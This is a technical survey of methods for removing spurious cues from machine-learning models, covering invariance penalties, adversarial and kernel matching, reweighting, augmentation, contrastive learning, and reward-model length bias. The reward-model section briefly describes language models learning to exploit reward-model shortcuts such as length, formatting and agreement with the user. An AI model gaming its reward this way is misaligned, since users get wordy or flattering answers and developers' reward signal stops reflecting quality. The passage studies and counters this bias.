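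Model selection matters because the test environment is supposed to be unseen. A researcher who uses test results to choose the strength of a penalty has already learned which cue fails there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method without a rule for model selection as incomplete. On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues used test results to select their IRM network, choosing the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. When Kamath and colleagues instead chose the network with the best training objective, it did worse on the test data than always predicting zero.

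The result still largely holds for this kind of benchmark. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes ERM as hard to beat and cites a 2024 theoretical result that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally outperform it when the predictor receives only the input. The 2025 paper gives conditions under which also giving the predictor information about the environment should help.

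Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with a newer method that rescales each environment's features during training. They used four DomainBed datasets, including the camera-trap pictures. They trained on three environments, tested on the fourth, and repeated this for every environment with four random seeds. Including several variants of the method, they did 384 training runs. They selected networks using only the training environments.

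ERM averaged 70.1% and the new method 68.5%. ERM was ahead on all four datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only four datasets, the test could not have given a p-value below 0.125.

Gupta and Sethi ran a control that used the new method's training code with its extra loss terms switched off and its scaling fixed. The control averaged 68.4%, so the way the code updated the network could account for the method's whole deficit in the main comparison. Published gains of one or two points could also come from such implementation details. However, the study does not test IRM, and one of the new method's loss terms was always zero because of a programming error.

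ERM can achieve its strong average results without finding stable rules. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) describes one rule with an error of 0.3 in every environment and another with an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 0.25. The second rule would also score better on a benchmark that averages over environments, although the first has a lower error in the worst environment.

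### When the environment affects the label

The methods described so far assume that a stable rule exists and is worth finding. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) considers cases where no such rule exists. If two hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the same lungs can get different labels. In general, no representation of the X-ray can then make the label independent of the hospital.

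They propose modelling the difference between environments instead of trying to remove it. For a yes-or-no label, the model is

P(y = 1 | x, e) = g(β · f(x) + γₑ)

where f is a neural network, β is a set of weights shared by all environments, and g turns a score into a probability. The offset γₑ raises or lowers every score in environment e. The offsets follow a normal distribution with mean zero, whose variance the model learns from the data. For a new hospital, the model averages over the possible offsets. With the usual choices of g, the more likely label then depends only on the sign of β · f(x).

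Slavutsky and Blei first tested their model on simulated data in which the environment affects the label directly. When this effect was a simple offset, their model came close to the lowest possible error, while ERM, IRM and V-REx moved further from that minimum as the effect grew. Their model also had the lowest error of the four when the effect was more complicated. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour affected the label by different amounts in different environments, their model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment, including those where the effect of colour was reversed.

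They also tested it on two kinds of real data. One task was to recognise tumour tissue in images from new hospitals, where their model had the highest accuracy. The other was to predict whether a molecule would be active in a laboratory test, where each environment was a group of molecules with a similar core structure. The table shows accuracy on new groups for four such tests.

| Laboratory test | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Model with offsets |
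|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0% | 86.2% | 80.6% | 90.8% |
| PCBA-686979 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 82.8% |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 86.6% |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 69.3% | 77.1% |

The molecule results may be less impressive than they look. On the second and third tests, the model's accuracy was the same in every repetition to three decimal places, which would happen if it predicted the more common answer for nearly every molecule. Its *Brier scores* are consistent with this. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the more common answer was right for 82.8% and 86.6% of the molecules, giving that answer the matching percentage as its probability for every molecule would score 0.142 and 0.116. The model scored slightly worse, at 0.149 and 0.120. It may therefore have avoided the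 other methods' overconfidence without learning much about the molecules.

The approach aims for a low average error over environments like those in training, while IRM aims for a rule that works even when a correlation reverses. The approach also assumes that the input carries no information about the offset, which is doubtful for X-rays from which the hospital can be identified. A single offset cannot represent a hospital whose criteria differ for only some kinds of patient.

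### When stable features are not enough

Even if stable features exist, using only them can discard useful information. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) study networks that outline organs, blood vessels and tumours in 3D scans. They prove that if the unstable features add any information about the label in an environment, then in that environment the best predictor using both kinds of feature outperforms the best one using only the stable features.

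This limit applies to a predictor that is optimal for its environment. Colour is also informative in the Colored MNIST test environment, but using it correctly requires knowing that its correlation with the label has reversed. The theorem therefore does not show that a network trained in other environments can use the extra information, so this has to be tested.

The MaskGen method gives the network both the raw scan and features from anatomix, an existing network whose features change little between types of scanner. A network trained on both in the ordinary way tends to rely on the raw scan, because it predicts the labels well in the training environment. MaskGen therefore blanks out random parts of the combined input during training, so that the network also has to learn to use the stable features.

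Diaz and colleagues compared different inputs on validation data from six collections of scans. The table shows *Dice scores*, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the scores for the best of three blanking rates.

| Collection | Stable features only | Both, no blanking | Both, with blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 64.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
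| BraTS (brain tumours) | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| CoW (brain blood vessels) | 51.7 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| HVSMR (hearts) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| PanDG (abdominal scans) | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Combining stable features with the raw scan, and training with blanking, did better than stable features alone on all six collections, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Without blanking, the combination did worse than stable features alone on three of the six. Networks trained without blanking also lost much of their performance on several collections when the raw scan was removed, which suggests that they depended on it. Adding unstable information therefore helped consistently only when training also limited the network's reliance on it.

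On test scans from new conditions, such as MRI after training on CT, MaskGen beat ERM on all six collections, by 1.7 to 23.2 points. ERM tied for last among ten methods in average rank, so there are fields where it is not hard to beat. But the strongest competitor relied on heavily altering the training images, and none of the ten methods was IRM or V-REx, which need environment labels. The results are evidence against using stable features alone, but they do not show how an invariance penalty would have done on these scans.

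## Making predictions independent of a named cue

Researchers often know which cue a network should ignore. Every background in Waterbirds was chosen when the dataset was made, and hospitals usually know which machine took each X-ray. If every training example has a label for the cue as well as for the task, researchers can train the network directly to make its features or predictions independent of the cue. They then don't need to discover the cue by comparing environments, as IRM tries to do. The cue labels are needed only during training.

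### Hiding the cue from the last layer

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and others developed in the mid-2010s, divides the network into three parts. A *feature extractor* turns the input into a representation. A label classifier predicts the task label from the representation, and a cue classifier tries to predict the cue from it. In the original version, the cue is the environment an example comes from. If L_label and L_cue are the average errors of the two classifiers, the parts have these goals:

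- The label classifier minimises L_label.
- The cue classifier minimises L_cue.
- The feature extractor minimises L_label − λL_cue, so it benefits when the cue is hard to predict.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the cue classifier allows all three parts to be trained at once. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back from the cue classifier by −λ. If a stronger water detector in the extractor would help the cue classifier, the reversed gradient weakens the detector instead. The cue classifier then learns to use any remaining traces of the background, and the extractor removes those in turn.

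If no classifier could recover the cue, the representation would have the same distribution on water as on land. But training shows only that one cue classifier has failed. Like a probe, that classifier can miss background information that the representation still encodes, and the label classifier could then use that information.

A kernel penalty replaces the cue classifier with a formula. The usual choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which for two distributions P and Q is

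MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω in Ω of (E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω])

Here P and Q are the distributions of the features on the two backgrounds, and Ω is a set of test functions. The MMD is the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over all functions in Ω. With a suitable Ω, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical.

In practice, one computes the squared MMD from a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. It is the average similarity between pairs of pictures with water backgrounds, plus the average between pairs with land backgrounds, minus twice the average between mixed pairs. If the background has no effect on the features, mixed pairs are as similar as the others and the squared MMD is zero. Training adds a multiple of it to the ordinary loss.

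### Why matching distributions can destroy the signal

Both methods push the features towards the same distribution for every value of the cue. This causes problems when the label is more common with one value than with another. For *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) built a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with 10% of those with land. The table assumes that half of the pictures have water, and compares a perfect classifier with one that calls the same share of pictures "waterbird" on both backgrounds, as matched features would require.

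| Classifier | Share called "waterbird" | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All pictures | 90% | 10% |
| Perfect | Waterbirds | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect | Landbirds | 0% | 0% |
| Equal shares | All pictures | 50% | 50% |
| Equal shares | Waterbirds | 56% | 100% |
| Equal shares | Landbirds | 0% | 44% |

The perfect classifier violates the requirement, while the other one satisfies it but is only 60% accurate. No classifier with equal shares can do better. When both values of the cue are equally common, the error rate is at least half the difference between the two base rates, here (90% − 10%)/2 = 40%. For pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, the minimum would be 16.5%. A network that never diagnosed pneumonia would have an error rate of 17.7%, so a network trained with features matched across these hospitals could improve on it by at most 1.2 percentage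 points.

The equal-shares classifier also depends on the background, since it recognises 56% of the waterbirds on water and all of them on land. The penalty can therefore create the reliance on the background that it was meant to remove. A classifier that ignored the background could meet the requirement only by calling the same share of waterbirds and landbirds "waterbird", and it would then ignore the bird too.

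Conditioning on the label avoids this conflict because it compares waterbirds on water only with waterbirds on land, and landbirds on water only with landbirds on land. The perfect classifier passes this test because its predictions for each type of bird are the same on both backgrounds.

### Which condition fits which causal picture

However, conditioning on the label is not always right. Veitch and colleagues derive the appropriate condition from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a model's output stay the same when only the cue changes. Ordinary datasets do not contain, for example, the same review written in two tones, so training on them cannot enforce this requirement directly. But a model that meets it must satisfy an independence condition that researchers can test on ordinary data.

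The derivation starts from the part of the input that the cue does not affect. A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on this part. How this part relates to the cue in the data depends on why the cue and the label are correlated. They may have a common cause (*confounding*), as when people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes. Or the data may include only some combinations of the two (*selection*). For example, a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews may include most romantic comedies but only excellent horror films.

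With f(X) for the model's output, Z for the cue and Y for the label, the conditions are as follows.

| Causal picture | Why cue and label are correlated | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding or selection | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Input causes label | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Input causes label | Selection only | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

The last row also assumes that the correlation is *purely spurious*, meaning that, given the cue and the unaffected part of the input, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

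A film's rating shapes the words of its review. If comedies get higher ratings, praise will be more common in their reviews, even though the genre does not cause it. This correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating, so predictions for different genres should be compared at the same rating. "Helpful" votes, by contrast, are an effect of the text. In this case, the parts of a text that its tone does not affect are uncorrelated with the tone. Holding the votes fixed would introduce a correlation, because a useful review with few votes probably lacks something else that attracts votes.

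These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because they concern distributions rather than individual inputs. For example, a classifier might answer "waterbird" if the bird faces left on water or right on land, and "landbird" otherwise. If half the birds in every group face left, its answer is independent of the background, with or without conditioning on the label, so either penalty is zero. Yet changing the background would change every answer. The conditions can also hold when the classifier depends on values of the cue that never occur in training. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as unavoidable without counterfactual data.

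Their experiments suggest that the gap matters less in practice than the choice of condition. They used BERT to predict product ratings after adding one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", so that the suffix predicted the rating. With the conditional penalty, which matches this causal structure, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predictions. With the unconditional penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and accuracy fell.

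In another test, the model predicted whether a product belonged in the "Clothing" category, and the cue was the review's sentiment. The researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. A model trained with the unconditional penalty was more sensitive to these changes than one trained with no penalty, which is consistent with the base-rate argument. When the task was to predict helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, the unconditional penalty helped most.

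Veitch and colleagues also proved that the best counterfactually invariant model in training remains the best such model on new data when the strength of the confounding or selection changes but the causal relations and the overall frequency of each label do not. The causal-direction cases need further assumptions.

A model that uses the cue may still do better everywhere. Suppose the input is a single bit that equals 1 exactly when the label and the cue are both 1. A counterfactually invariant model has to ignore this bit, even though the label is always 1 when the bit is 1.

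### Weighting the data before matching

Makar and colleagues deal with unequal base rates by changing the weights of the examples. Each example with label y and cue v gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

In the table's data, a picture from a common group gets a weight of 0.56 and one from a rare group gets a weight of 5. Waterbirds then make up half of the total weight on each background, so the unconditional penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy. Makar and colleagues use the weights in both the ordinary loss and the MMD penalty.

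Weighting the pictures would be enough with unlimited data, but when data is limited, a few heavily weighted pictures make the result unreliable. The penalty helps by ruling out models that use the cue. For a linear model, let Δ be the difference between the average inputs on the two backgrounds in the weighted data. If the MMD is at most τ, the component of the model's weight vector in the direction of Δ is at most τ/‖Δ‖, so the limit is tightest when the backgrounds look very different. The penalty improved predictions even when bird and background were uncorrelated in the training data.

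The researchers also trained networks to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the cue. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table shows the AUC on new data with the same correlation and on data without it.

| Method | Same correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
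| Unconditional penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty conditional on the label | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and unconditional penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best on the data without the correlation, but it did not remove the shortcut. A network that ignored sex and everything sex affects in an X-ray should get about the same AUC on both test sets, but this one's AUC was 0.10 lower without the correlation. With the conditional penalty, the drop was only 0.02, so that network seems to have relied less on the shortcut but also learned less about pneumonia. The baseline was also weaker than expected, since ordinary training scored 0.71 on the data with the correlation and ranking patients by sex alone would score about 0.86. Some of the differences may therefore come from how well each network trained.

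Makar and colleagues suspect that the conditional penalty did poorly because it is hard to estimate from small batches. If waterbirds on land make up 5% of the data, a batch of 64 pictures contains about three of them. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which may be why the conditional penalty worked better for them.

The weighted method handles a single cue with two values. A cue with m values would need m(m − 1)/2 pairwise penalties, or 45 for ten kinds of background. All these methods also require retraining. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) makes similar causal assumptions but edits the input at test time. For example, if a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies uses gender as a shortcut, a language model rewrites the names and pronouns in each biography and leaves the rest unchanged. This acts on individual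 texts, as counterfactual invariance requires, but it depends on the language model changing nothing except the cue.

### Penalties on the weights themselves

A simpler idea is to use ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, and hope that it shrinks the shortcut's weight. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed this for a linear last layer. Its inputs are concepts that experts know to be causes of the label, other causes that nobody has identified, and shortcuts. They compared four penalties:

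- **L2** adds up the squared weights.
- **L1** adds up their absolute values, which tends to set many weights to zero.
- **EYE** combines the two in a way that favours the concepts experts know.
- **Causal-effect regularisation** is an L2 penalty that is stronger for features with a smaller estimated effect on the label.

Hong and colleagues conclude that L1 and EYE can enlarge a shortcut's weight, while L2 and causal-effect regularisation can only shrink it. A simple example confirms the claim about L1. Suppose the label is the sum of two unidentified causes and the shortcut equals the same sum. Using the two causes requires two weights of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2, while using the shortcut requires one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. Minimising the L1 penalty therefore favours the shortcut.

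The claim about L2 does not hold in general. For example, if a core feature equals the label and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both with a variance of 1, the best weights without a penalty are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 to the mean squared error changes them to 0.73 and 0.23, because L2 tends to spread weight across correlated features. The proof shows only that L2 shrinks certain combinations of weights, not that it shrinks each one.

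Their results on synthetic data matched this example. When the shortcut was correlated with the unidentified causes, L2, L1 and EYE all increased the model's reliance on it. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known concepts, all the penalties worked, because L1 and L2 left those concepts unpenalised and the model could use them instead of the shortcut. The penalties stopped working even in this case when the researchers replaced the linear model with a small neural network.

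Causal-effect regularisation worked in all the linear tests, but the researchers had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, which essentially identified the shortcut in advance. In the L2 example, a penalty 1,000 times as strong on the shortcut would reduce its weight to about 0.001. Someone who cannot estimate the effects accurately would not get this result.

### Reward models that score length

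Similar problems arise in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people prefer. The reward model gives answer A a score r(A), and the standard Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training a reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices people made between answers. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the language model can learn to use any shortcut in the reward model. If people tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may give higher scores for length, and the language model may become wordy. Formatting and agreement with the user's opinion can also become shortcuts.

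Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example from the reward model FsfairX. Given two answers to the question "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?", it scored a long one with bold text slightly above a short, correct one, even though the long answer invented an "autumn hormone".

Length is hard to remove as a cue because it is sometimes relevant. A longer answer may explain more, so good answers may be more common among long ones, just as waterbirds are more common on water. If so, requiring scores to be independent of length would penalise quality.

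The clearest evidence that length itself affects scores comes from editing answers. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They lengthened steps by repeating text or having a language model reword them, without changing the meaning or correctness. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

### Changing the training pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the core features instead of the cues. Their method, Crome, has three steps:

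1. A language model lists what should matter in an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. Each original and its rewrite form a new pair with a known winner.
2. The method takes two answers, either original or rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the pair counts as a tie.
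3. The reward model trains on the original pairs, the edited pairs and the ties. Only new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about are kept.

If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The ties matter because an improved answer is often also longer, so a reward model trained only on edited pairs could learn to favour length. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version without them.

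With the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as the reward model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, averaged 82.5%. On RewardBench's safety questions, Crome raised accuracy from 77.5% to 87.1%. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, however, Crome scored 65.8% on difficult chat questions, compared with 69.2% for RRM.

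Much of the sensitivity to wording remained. Changing the form of the test inputs but not their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%. One possible reason is that the ties train the reward model to ignore length only when neither answer fits the question, so it could still let length affect its scores when both answers fit. Crome also needs a capable language model to write the edits, although it still beat RRM on average when the open model Gemma 3 replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash.

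### Splitting the representation

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the network instead of the data. Their CausalRM divides the representation into a "causal" part, which should contain what matters for quality, and a "non-causal" part for everything else. The score depends only on the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts. An adversarial classifier tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and a gradient reversal layer trains the network to remove from that part whatever helps the classifier.

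In domain-adversarial training, the adversary removes the cue from the features that determine the prediction. In CausalRM, it instead removes information about preferences from the non-causal part, the features that the score ignores. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, length helps to predict their preferences, so the adversary removes it from the non-causal part. Because the decoder still requires length, training tends to move it into the causal part. Only the limit on how much information the causal part can hold counteracts this.

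CausalRM nevertheless performs well. In one experiment, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They then tested the models on dialogue pairs in which the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on unaltered data. CausalRM scored 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points. The test measures reliance on a fixed phrase, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of sycophancy. Such reliance may be much easier to remove than a preference for answers that agree with the user.

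On mathematical problems, CausalRM's average score hardly changed with answer length, while the other reward models gave shorter answers higher scores. This comparison used different answers, so it is weaker evidence than editing the length of the same answers would be. Language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems in the main test sets, compared with 67.8% with an ordinary reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative.

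Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when such a split is possible. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer, and call a factor non-spurious if it is independent of a labelled cue such as length. They prove that a model can recover the information in the non-spurious factors if the distribution of the spurious ones varies enough with the cue. Two values of the cue can be enough. But if better answers tend to be longer, quality is not independent of length, so it would count as spurious and be discarded.

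Another method handles cues without labels by using differences between the people who judge the answers. If each judge's score is a weighted sum of some of the factors, and the weights vary enough between judges, the method can provably recover the factors that every judge uses. These are exactly the non-spurious factors only if every judge uses all of them and no spurious factor influences every judge. If all the judges like long answers, for example, the method treats length as part of quality.

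### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers can also correct a reward model's scores for length when they use the model. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount for each character or token. CoLD, the method of Zheng and colleagues, adds a second network that estimates how much length contributes to a score. The two networks are trained together, with one penalty that reduces the correlation between the reward model's scores and length, and another that increases the correlation between the second network's output and length. CoLD then subtracts the estimated bias and a fixed amount per token to get the final score.

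The researchers used the corrected scores to choose the best of 16 solutions by Llama 3 70B. On MATH500, a set of math problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313. A fixed length penalty alone left accuracy unchanged. Two weaker language models gained at most one percentage point on the same problems. The correlation penalty does not condition on whether a step is correct, so it could discard useful information where correct steps really are longer.

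Shinoda and colleagues correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They measure five cues: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the question. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each cue. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median over the examples. This changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX.

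The table compares this with a fixed length penalty on RewardBench, split by whether the better answer was the longer or the shorter one.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| GRM | Neurons | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% |
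| FsfairX | Neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% |

FsfairX had a strong length bias, with a gap of 17 percentage points, and changing its neurons did not reduce the gap. The length penalty halved the gap and lowered performance on the other pairs by less than two points. When FsfairX chose between answers for a new training set, it picked the longer one 63% of the time with or without the change to its neurons. For GRM, the change lowered the share from 55% to 52%.

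The neurons may have had little effect because their correlation with length shows that they encode length, not that the score depends on them. Other neurons may carry the same information. Language models trained on the corrected preferences still improved somewhat. For Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX.

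The correction also made one bias slightly worse. When the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.6% for GRM and from 75.6% to 74.9% for FsfairX, even though paragraph count was one of the five cues. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the changes for different cues may interfere with one another.

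## Training on altered copies of the input

Training on altered copies compares each input with an edited version of itself. The aim is to keep a network's answer the same when, for example, only the background behind a particular bird changes, which independence penalties do not ensure. A *counterfactual edit* changes a spurious cue but not the correct label. The researcher has to be able to make the edit, but does not need a label for the cue on every training example.

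### An edit as a simulated intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, explain in causal terms why such edits help. In their example, a network is trained to distinguish cows from camels, and the country where a photographer works affects both the animal and the landscape. The landscape therefore predicts the animal without causing it. Moving cows to a desert and photographing them there could break this link. Statisticians call this an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer influence it. Randomly changing the colours in existing photographs can have a similar effect on the data.

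An edit is equivalent to an intervention only under a condition. Let h_d stand for the features that come from the landscape, h_y for those that come from the animal, and f_X for the process that turns both into a picture. The condition is

aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)

where "aug" edits the finished picture and "do" changes the landscape before anyone takes it. Both routes must lead to the same picture. Shifting all the hues at random breaks the condition if colour helps to distinguish the animals, because the edit then changes h_y as well. Pasting a bird onto a new background comes closer but is not exact, since the bird keeps the lighting of the old scene.

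Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose among ten standard edits, such as rotation or a change of brightness. For each edit, they train a classifier to identify which environment an edited picture came from, then keep the edits for which the classifier is least accurate. This selection could go wrong when label and environment are correlated, because an edit that obscures the animal then also makes the environment harder to identify. The researchers acknowledge that one usually cannot check whether the edits cover every spurious cue or damage the core feature.

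### The general loss

Most methods of this kind minimise some version of the same loss. Let x̃ be a randomly edited copy of the input x (sometimes x itself), y the label, f the model's output, and D a measure of how far apart two outputs are:

minimise E[ℓ(f(x̃), y)] + λ E[D(f(x), f(x̃))]

Training only on the error on the edited inputs is ordinary *data augmentation*. Adding the penalty on the difference between the two predictions makes it *consistency training*. The penalty alone is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same answer has a penalty of zero.

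In the two-weight example, where the core feature has size 1 and the cue has size 2, the edit turns y(1, 2) into y(1, −2). If every example has a flipped copy, the average of yx is (1, 0), compared with (1, 1.8) when only 5% of examples are flipped. Gradient descent on the full dataset, starting from zero, then never gives the cue any weight, even without the penalty. If the penalty is the squared difference between the model's outputs on an example and its flipped copy, it equals (4w₂)² = 16w₂², so it shrinks only the cue's weight.

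The penalty is more useful when the network can fit the copies while still relying on the cue. A network that is 99% sure of "waterbird" when a gull is on water and 60% sure when it is on land classifies both images correctly, but it still incurs the penalty because its confidence depends on the background. The penalty also works on unlabelled inputs. With text, it can train a language model to answer similarly whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion.

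### When edits separate content from style

Edits can shape a representation even when a network trains on unlabelled images, as in *self-supervised learning*. One common form, *contrastive learning*, trains the network to give similar representations to two edited copies of the same image and dissimilar ones to different images. A small classifier can then learn the actual task from these representations.

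von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the features that the edits leave unchanged *content* and those that the edits may change *style*. They prove that training can recover exactly the content under these assumptions:

- The image is a smooth, invertible function of content and style, so it loses no information about either.
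- Content and style vary continuously, and every combination of the two has a positive probability density.
- Both copies have the same content.
- Every style feature has some chance of changing, though the features need not all change at once. The possible changes must include small ones.

Let g be a smooth network whose output has as many dimensions as the content, each between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns networks that minimise

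E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where H is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread out evenly. With unlimited data, the output g(x) is then an invertible function of the content alone. The squared difference removes style, because if the output depended on a style feature, some edits would change it. The entropy keeps the content, because discarding part of it would leave the outputs less evenly spread.

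The theorem allows content and style to be correlated, as a core feature and a spurious cue are, but the assumption about combinations rules out a cue that always matches the content. In simulations where content influenced style, a regression on the learned representation recovered about 80% of the variation in style, compared with 7% when the two were independent. The higher figure is probably because content predicts style. A probe can therefore find traces of the background in a representation that encodes only the bird.

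The edits alone determine what counts as content. If no edit changes the background, the background is content and the representation keeps it. If the edits change the birds' colour, colour is style and the representation loses it, even if colour distinguishes two species. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common edits on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, including teapots, hares and cows. The table shows how well simple models recovered three features from the representation, measured by accuracy for the kind of object and by the share of variation explained for the other two.

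| What differed between the copies | Kind of object | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random crops | 14% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Hues, changed before rendering | 100% | 0.59 | 0.00 |

With crops alone, the representation contained the background hue but nothing about the object, since accuracy at identifying the object was 14%, which is chance for seven kinds. The crops must have preserved the object's identity, because the same crops with colour distortion gave 100% accuracy. The network probably matched copies by their background hue, which cropping does not change, so it did not have to learn about the objects. Distorting the colours after rendering worked much less well than changing the hues before rendering, so editing pixels may not isolate the feature the edit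 is meant to change.

### Shortcuts inside contrastive learning

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, show that the contrastive loss itself permits this. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the representations of two copies of an image, sᵢ is the similarity to another image i, and the temperature τ is a constant. The loss is low when the copies are much more similar to each other than to other images, whichever feature makes them so. For an idealised dataset, Robinson and colleagues prove that some networks reach the lowest possible loss while discarding a given feature, and others reach it while keeping that feature.

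This is consistent with the theorem about content and style. In that theorem, the representation has exactly as many dimensions as the content, so the outputs can spread out evenly only if they use all of the content. In the idealised dataset, each feature can fill the whole representation by itself, so the outputs can spread out evenly without using the other features.

The researchers trained 33 networks on images that each combined one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Networks with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to images that are hard to tell apart, often because they share the features the network already uses. At lower temperatures, the networks represented shape and texture better, but colour worse.

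To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues subtract a small number ε from s⁺ and add ε to every sᵢ. If two copies have a similarity of 0.9 and another image has one of 0.5, ε = 0.1 halves the gap from 0.4 to 0.2. A feature that was just good enough to separate the images no longer is, so training favors learning others. Training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one improved all three features. The gain on ordinary photographs was small, from 80.4% to 81.1% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, the share of variation explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

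### Varying only what is spurious

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that varying everything that differs between environments discards useful information. For example, the background in a camera-trap picture shows whether the camera is in a Kenyan savanna or a Guatemalan forest. Only the savanna has wild elephants, so the background helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. The number of trees behind the animal also varies between cameras, but it is not a reliable clue to the species.

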